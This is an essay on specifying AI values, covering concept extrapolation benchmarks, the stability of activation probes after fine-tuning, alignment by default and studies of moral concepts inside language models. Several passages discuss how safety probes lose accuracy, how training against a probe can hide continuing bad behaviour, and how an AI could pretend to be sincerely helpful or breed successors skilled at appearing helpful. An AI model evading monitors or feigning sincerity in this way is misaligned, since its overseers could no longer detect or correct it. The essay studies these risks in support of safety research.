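Suppose one plan scores 150 for contentment and 1 for friendship, and another scores 60 for both. A simple average ranks the first plan higher, by 75.5 to 60. The sum of logarithms ranks the second higher, because a very low score under either definition reduces the sum sharply.

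Armstrong calls this kind of mixture a placeholder rather than a full method. It doesn't work if whatever is good under one definition is bad under another. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast, pointed out that such opposites are easy to invent. For example, someone might want a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Armstrong would ignore a reversal like this unless something in the person's behaviour suggested it. This is sensible, but it requires the AI to already know which changes matter to people, which is close to Miles's point. Armstrong says no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail, so he considers experiments more useful.

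### Tests with faces and coins

The first test was HappyFaces, which Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022). In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every other face has "SAD", so the labels don't show whether the task is to read the expression or the word. Some of the unlabelled pictures combine a smile with "SAD" or a face without a smile with "HAPPY". The algorithm has to use these pictures to learn two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word.

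The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a balanced set of pictures. A score of 75% is no achievement, because two classifiers that both read only the word would get that score, with one right 100% of the time and the other 50%. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched, and averaged 90.3% as that share varied from 0 to 30%.

An earlier method, DivDis, works best when about half of the pictures are mismatched. Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several classifiers that fit the labelled data but disagree elsewhere, then choose between them with a little extra information, such as a few new labels. To encourage disagreement, training penalises the mutual information between the classifiers' predictions. If words and expressions are each evenly balanced and a share m of the pictures is mismatched, two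 perfect classifiers share

1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

bits. This is zero when half of the pictures are mismatched, but 0.53 bits when only a tenth are, so the method then penalises the correct answer. The rarer case matters more for value specification, because designers would want an AI to notice a split before half the population had changed beyond recognition.

A commenter objected that HappyFaces is a clustering problem, because an algorithm could sort the pictures into four groups, use the labels to identify two of them, and build both classifiers from the result. He added that two classifiers might not be enough if a concept could split in other ways. The benchmark makes the task easier by fixing the number of meanings at two, whereas a concept like flourishing could split into many.

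Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied their method, ACE, to an agent in a simple platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places and gave no further rewards. ACE explored 50 of the new levels and formed two possible reward functions. One version of the agent maximised their average. For another, a person looked at one picture typical of each function and said which was right, and the agent then trained on that function's estimates. All four agents in the comparison faced 50,000 new levels:

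| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.7% |

The standard agent barely beat the simple rule and sometimes jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it. A single answer from a person made a large difference, but the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not test an agent trained with the true reward on these levels, so it is unclear how many of its failures came from the wrong goal and how many from lack of skill.

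CoinRun also has a much simpler solution. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Designers can do this if they know which features will separate and can produce examples, but they can't collect examples of people who have changed themselves in ways nobody has invented yet.

A commenter on the CoinRun results was less worried about the general problem, arguing that any AI that can do science must be able to notice when two hypotheses fit its data and find a way to decide between them. The commenter added that an AI that can't do this isn't very dangerous. But an AI can learn from experiments how an altered brain works without learning whether the person is flourishing. It would also have to treat people's answers as evidence about its goal, which scientific ability alone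 doesn't guarantee.

Later work on such methods has had mixed results. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports that ACE matches or outperforms existing methods when the training labels fit two features perfectly. But *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that methods like DivDis depend heavily on the underlying learning algorithm. Using the second-best algorithm reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and producing more hypotheses did not solve the problem.

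### Concept directions after further training

Even if "flourishing" never splits, its direction in the model may change. Researchers study this by fitting a probe to one version of a model and applying it unchanged to a later one. They usually measure the probe's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it scores a random example of the concept above a random non-example.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update, using two language models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm, lowering AUC by 0.05 or more for only 1.9% of probes. Fine-tuning did much more damage. Depending on the method, 43–54% of probes lost at least that much, and 13.75% fell below an AUC of 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable.

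The damage also depended on the concept. These figures cover all the updates together:

| What the probe detects | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 7.9% | 0% |

Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain why the personal-information probes did worst. But fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probes fairly stable, so training a behaviour doesn't always disrupt the related direction.

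Tsatsos (2026) got better results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to the developer's chat version of each model and to versions that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. The direction from safe to unsafe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos used the same collection of prompts that Duan used for refusal probes, which were the most stable probes in Duan's study.

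A direction can rotate without ruining a probe because the probe responds only to changes along its own weight vector. If rotation were the only cause of error and the two classes formed equal round clouds, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them after a rotation of θ, or 87% for 30°. On the DeepSeek versions, the probes kept 88–98%. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety and found that most rotated by similar amounts, so the safety direction doesn't seem unusually unstable.

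However, a good AUC only means that the order of the examples is mostly right, and the boundary can still move. At their default threshold, the original probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and 38–68% on the DeepSeek versions. A flourishing probe could likewise keep ranking most ordinary lives correctly while classifying more and more people who only look happy as flourishing.

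Sparse autoencoder features can also change their role. Tsatsos describes work by Galichin and colleagues (2026), who applied autoencoders trained on base models to the corresponding chat models. The reconstructions were only 7–8% worse and the features remained relevant, but they were active in different patterns. A researcher's label for a feature from before fine-tuning might therefore be inaccurate afterwards.

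Fewer studies cover long periods of ordinary learning. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes early in a model's initial training to predict how well it would do on tasks. One type, fitted at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the end of training. Another type's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. So some signals last through a lot of learning, although a model's chance of success is much simpler than whether someone's life is going well.

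The risk is greater if training uses the probe as a target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can then fall as the activations drift, even though the bad behaviour continues. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, activations also drifted without training against a probe, so designers would need to check that the direction still has the same meaning after any substantial training.

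The model usually still represents the concept after its direction moves. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. He also repaired the old probes without using labels. He ran the same texts through both versions of the model and fitted a map A that turns the new activations h′ back into the old ones, so that the old probe could read Ah′ instead of h′. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in the test, where a repair meant regaining at least half of the lost AUC or rising above 0.70. Random rotations and mismatched texts did not work, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two versions.

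This is encouraging for concepts that have only moved within the model, but it doesn't help when one concept has split into two. The map recovers what the old model would have computed, including its mistakes. Suppose the AI has since learned to distinguish people who are content because their lives are going well from people who have altered their brains to feel content. If the old model didn't make that distinction, the map would erase it. A new probe could use it, but someone would first have to decide whether the second group is flourishing.

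## Is "human values" the kind of concept that can be a target?

Trees are a convenient example because people mostly agree about which things are trees, and anyone can look at one. Values may be harder, and how much harder depends on what the designers choose as the target. Suppose Maria asks an AI to look after her garden while she is away. The AI's goal might be to keep the trees healthy. Trees are among the things people value, like friends or good health, and they exist whatever anyone thinks about them. Or its goal might be to serve human values in general, and then it has to weigh the trees against everything else that matters to people. Or its goal might be to do what Maria intended, which presumably included watering the trees and leaving the neighbour's hedge alone, although she mentioned neither.

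A model could have an excellent concept of trees without having any single concept of human values. Even if it had both, it could still misjudge what Maria meant.

### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asked whether ordinary training might produce an AI that pursues human values without anyone having to find the concept inside it. A network would first learn to predict the world and form a concept of human values in the process. Further training on data about what people want would then make that concept its goal.

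A model can predict well without forming a usable concept. A simulation of every molecule in Maria's body would predict everything she does, so it would contain her values, but only in the way her body does. Someone who wanted to use those values as a goal would still have to work out which features of the simulation correspond to them. The same is true of the concept "tree" in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet real networks often represent "tree" with one direction or even one neuron. Wentworth explains this with the natural abstraction hypothesis.

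Wentworth thought this could work for values too. Values are a property of people, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees, and a good summary of what people are like should include what they want. He didn't think the haphazard way evolution produced human values ruled this out, since evolution produced trees haphazardly too. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

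Wentworth was much less hopeful about the further training. Any data about what people want, such as their ratings of an AI's answers, is only a proxy for their values, and a network that learned the proxy exactly would pursue high ratings. He hopes the ratings are noisy enough that "what people value", a concept the network already has, may predict them about as well as a detailed model of the raters would. The data must therefore be good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal how the raters go wrong, and he accepts that such data may not exist.

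Assuming the concept exists, he put the chance of this working at 10–20%. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, which matches his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. He guessed half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was that developers would try many training methods and keep the systems that seemed to work, which would favour systems that are good at giving that impression.

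This is the same problem as the two reporters in the vault. A commenter on a later summary doubted that suitably noisy data would be enough to solve it. Noise also becomes less useful as the data grow, because random errors average out and leave the systematic ones, which a network can learn. Suppose raters give flattering answers an extra 0.1 points, while ratings of similar answers vary by about 1 point. If we compare 100 flattering answers with 100 plain ones, the uncertainty in the difference is about 0.14 points, which hides the bias. With 10,000 of each, the uncertainty falls to about 0.014 points and the bias is obvious.

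Wentworth also admitted that nobody knows the "type signature" of human values, meaning what kind of thing they are. They might be a ranking of outcomes, a set of rules, or a process by which people change their minds. If designers don't know which of these to look for, they could fail to recognise the concept even if the model represented it as a single direction.

He later said that the 70% referred to the things people care about, and that he had since raised it to 85% or more. He was less sure that "human values" is a natural concept in its own right, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures. The original post doesn't make this distinction and gives the 70% to human values, so the clarification substantially weakens the original claim.

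Another commenter gives a toy example of why the distinction matters. Suppose everyone describes the world as either good or bad, and everyone agrees that we should keep a good world and change a bad one. They share a concept and even a policy, but if they disagree about which worlds are good, an AI that learned only what they share could not determine which worlds to keep and which to change.

### Gao's objection

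The AI researcher Leo Gao used to hope that language models would learn human values from text and that designers would then only have to point to them. In *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023), he explains why he became more pessimistic.

People's brains use some procedure to decide whether something is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool it. A model trained to predict people will learn this procedure because it determines what they say and do. For example, someone might admire a plastic tree because they think it is real. People are also trying to refer to what is *really* a tree, and they might get closer to that by studying biology. But working out what they would eventually conclude does little to help a model predict them now.

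The concept of human values that is most useful for predicting people is a model of what they currently approve of, mistakes included. An AI that maximised this might fill the universe with pictures of smiling humans. What people would want on reflection is a different concept, and it may not be well defined. People might never settle on an answer, settle on a wrong one, or take far too long.

Telling the model in words that we mean the real thing doesn't solve this. Gao imagines a person in a room with a computer that simulates the surroundings molecule by molecule. The person understands that we are asking what is actually going on, but still has to work that out from the simulated molecules.

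One argument holds that the right concept should be easy to specify. Gao credits Collin Burns with the idea that a fairly short list of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge would distinguish "true" from "what people believe". Gao accepts that such a list would be a short description in theory. But a short description can require an enormous amount of computation, so training might never produce a network that carries it out.

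His objection seems much stronger for values than for trees. Real trees exist, and telling them from fakes helps a model predict the world. Much of Gao's remaining optimism rests on the possibility that models will learn such distinctions, though he expects an AI's way of representing the world to become less human as it becomes more capable. But nothing in the world corresponds to what humanity would want after ideal reflection, because nobody has finished reflecting. A model can learn from records of people changing their minds, but these show which arguments persuaded people, whether or not the arguments were good.

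One commenter suggested that the ordinary, fallible concepts might be good enough if the AI only has to be honest, accept correction and help people build a better successor. Gao found this plausible and said his argument was about systems in the limit of very superhuman capability. The commenter also pointed out that human societies drift away from any ideal too. Gao answered that people would endorse some kinds of drift and not others, and that his concern was an AI that pursues the wrong thing from the start.

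Another commenter expected future models to learn by acting in the world while a person gave feedback, and thought this would force them to connect human words to real things. Gao replied that a papier-mâché tree could still fool the person giving the feedback.

### Misreading a person's concepts

To learn what Maria intends, an AI has to know how she understands her situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when an observer gets this wrong. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. The standard version assumes that people plan with an accurate picture of the world, so someone who stands in a bike lane without noticing it appears to want to be hit by a bicycle.

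Let T give the true probabilities of what happens after each action, and T̃ the probabilities the person plans with. Rane and colleagues compare an observer that takes T̃ into account with one that wrongly assumes T. The difference in how well the two would then do on the real task is at most

[γ · R_max / (1 − γ)²] · max ‖T − T̃‖₁,

where R_max is the size of the largest reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. The last factor is the largest total difference between the two sets of probabilities for any one action.

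If the person's understanding is accurate, the bound is zero. For a small misunderstanding, the bound grows quickly as the distant future matters more. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a mismatch of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 0.9. The bound is uninformative for serious misunderstandings. Someone who thinks an open door is locked has a mismatch of 2, which gives a bound of 180, although no two ways of acting could differ by more than 20 in this example. The case for taking large misunderstandings seriously therefore has to come from the simulation and the experiment.

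Both use situations like this one. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. Sometimes the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she thinks all the buildings are locked. Over three trips, she goes to the bakery once, when the way is clear, and to the restaurant twice.

Suppose an observer expects people to act on their preferences 95% of the time. If it assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked buildings, her three trips have a probability of 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 0.002 if she prefers the bakery and 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.045 if she prefers the restaurant, so it concludes at odds of 19 to 1 that she prefers the restaurant. But if the observer also considers that she may not know, it has another explanation. If she prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the unlocked buildings, all three trips fit her preference and have a probability of 0.95³ ≈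 0.86. If every combination of preference and knowledge is equally likely at the start, the odds are more than 9 to 1 that she prefers the bakery.

In the simulation, the standard method was also confident and wrong, while the joint method, which inferred beliefs and preferences together, was right. Rane and colleagues showed the same routes to 100 people. At least 98% correctly inferred the preference in each of the three easier scenarios, and 70% did in the hard one. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's, though only across four scenarios. The instructions had also warned participants that some walkers might not notice the openings.

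The experimenters gave the joint method a similar advantage by specifying the one thing a walker might misunderstand. An AI looking after a garden would have to think of the possible misunderstandings itself.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. This ordering is too strict. Miles argued that people's values affect how they extend their concepts to new situations, so an AI may need to learn some of both together.

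### Moral concepts inside language models

Several recent studies have looked for values inside language models. Many use moral foundations theory, according to which people's moral judgements draw on separate concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of these five concerns in 14 models, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

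All five directions carried some information in all seven models trained only to predict text, so models can learn them without later training on human preferences. But the directions separated the posts weakly. The typical gap between posts about a concern and baseline posts about social norms was 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, then even at the largest gap, the scores would correctly rank a random pair, one post from each group, only about 69% of the time.

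Morality also seems to have no single direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes for six moral concerns, including liberty. The average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts. If every pair had a similarity of 0.26, the average of the six directions would account for about 38% of each one's squared length, compared with 17% for unrelated directions. The concerns therefore overlap, but designers who used only the shared part as "human values" would lose most of what distinguishes them. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and each probe was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences.

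Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Most of a dilemma's direction lay outside the plane spanned by the directions for its two concerns. An AI with good concepts of care and authority would therefore still need a way to weigh them against each other, which is much of what people mean by having values.

Different kinds of goodness can also overlap inside a model. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate sentences for morality, grammar or the price of an object mentioned in the sentence. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar. Its price ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the action described, but only 0.30 with the logarithm of the real price. When the researchers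 reversed the moral component of its activations, its price ratings became more accurate, with the correlation rising from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The commercial models they tested judged grammar well, but morality also affected the price ratings of some.

The models' moral ratings themselves correlated closely with people's (0.91 to 0.99) and depended little on grammar or price. This is encouraging, although some of the actions, such as donating a kidney to a stranger and selling fake cancer drugs, are easy to judge.

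*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models organise values as people do. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible values such as achievement and power close together and conflicting values on opposite sides. With 20 values spaced 18° apart, two values k steps apart should have a similarity of cos(18° × k). The researchers found a steering vector for each value and checked whether the similarities between vectors ranked the pairs of values in the same order as this formula.

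| How they found the vectors | Rank correlation before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Optimised to change the model's answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The optimised vectors were about as good as those from the other methods at making the model choose answers that expressed the intended value, but their effects on other values were much less predictable. With the other methods, steering towards one value tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. So a vector that changes a model's answers in the right way may have little to do with the human concept, and designers who test only the intended value won't notice.

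The results vary in how much they depend on wording. Abootorabi and colleagues found the same contrast between methods after paraphrasing all their examples. But Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained a probe to tell whether a question asked about a rule or about an action's consequences, and its accuracy fell from 100% on the usual templates to 59% on 32 newly written questions. Guessing could easily produce that score, and a keyword search got 75%.

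Models' answers also depend on presentation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts on everyday conflicts stayed fairly stable after superficial edits, but often changed when the story was told from another point of view. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that social framing alone can shift a model's moral judgements, including in harmful directions.

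There is less evidence about cultures. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) found value directions in English text that also worked on questionnaires in other languages, including Chinese and Korean. But *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that multilingual benchmarks show models' moral judgements varying substantially between languages. Both findings can be true, because a model may use the same concept of tradition in every language but weight it differently. A translated questionnaire also doesn't test whether the concept matches what people in another culture mean by tradition, and Abootorabi and colleagues leave that question open.

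Steering models along these directions changes their answers. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern that Yu and colleagues tested, scores on a moral questionnaire rose or fell roughly in proportion to the strength of steering. Shi's direction shifted judgements about whether actions were acceptable, although the model's overall accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%. Most of these tests measure ratings or choices between prepared answers, which may not predict behaviour. Someone who changes their answer about loyalty on a questionnaire may not treat their friends any differently. Cho and colleagues describe the link between internal values and actual choices as a major subject for future work.

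Specifying a model's values would be easier if a single direction for good and bad controlled its behaviour in general. A possible sign of such a direction is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Cho and colleagues suspect that this training reverses one or more of the overlapping kinds of goodness. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no general direction for misalignment that transferred between misaligned models. How badly a model responded to a prompt depended largely on how close the prompt was to the harmful training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. This is evidence against a single direction that designers could use to make a model behave well in general.

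### Comparing the targets

Designers could choose a less ambitious goal than human values. The table compares four candidates.

| Target | What makes it true that the AI succeeded | Where examples could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Human flourishing | How people's lives are going, with no clear answer for some unusual lives | Stories and videos of people living well or badly |
| Idealised volition | What people would want if they knew more and thought longer, if there is an answer | Discussions of the idea, but no actual cases |
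| Corrigibility, or accepting correction | Whether people can still correct the AI, and whether it would try to stop them | Records of an AI's behaviour, which don't show its motives |
| Following instructions | What the user asked for and meant | Large numbers of requests with good and bad responses |

Idealised volition is the most appealing target in principle, but the worst grounded. People can discuss it fluently even if it doesn't refer to anything. They can also easily imagine a voting system that satisfies every reasonable condition of fairness, though the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no system satisfies all the conditions on one short list. Similarly, a model could have a clear concept of idealised volition even if nothing fits that concept.

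Flourishing is easier to locate, since designers can compare lives that are going well with lives that are going badly. Targeting it also gives the AI a reason to protect people whose instructions are foolish. But the AI then acts on its own concept of flourishing, so any error in that concept affects everyone.

If the target is following instructions, nobody has to settle what a good life is. The user can often say whether the AI did what they meant, and can correct it if it didn't. There are also signs that something like this target exists inside models. Han and colleagues compared the directions a model uses when it expresses a value on its own with those it uses when told to express it, and found that they overlapped only partly. The part specific to being told made the model more compliant with instructions in general, even in translation and in jailbreaking, where a user tries to get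 round a model's safety training. Jailbreaking also shows the weakness of compliance as a goal, because whether a compliant AI behaves well depends on what its user wants.

Corrigibility could make up for errors in any of the other targets, as long as people notice them in time. Wentworth argues for targeting human values instead because errors may compound when AI systems design their successors. A system that is good at appearing helpful might build one that is even better at appearing helpful, while a system with a basically correct model of human values would try to pass those values on. He concedes that nobody could be sure which kind of system they had.

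Byrnes identifies a problem that affects corrigibility and following instructions more than flourishing. Those two targets require finding the AI's representation of its own sincerity. Nobody outside the AI can label the moments when "I am being sincerely helpful" is true of it, because an AI that is only pretending could produce the same words and actions. Showing it a video of a helpful nurse would only locate its idea of somebody else being helpful.

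Researchers could try to create labelled examples by deliberately training some models to be insincere, as they have done with models that keep secrets. A probe could then compare these models with honest ones. But this would work only if insincerity that developed by accident looked the same inside a model as insincerity that was trained in deliberately.
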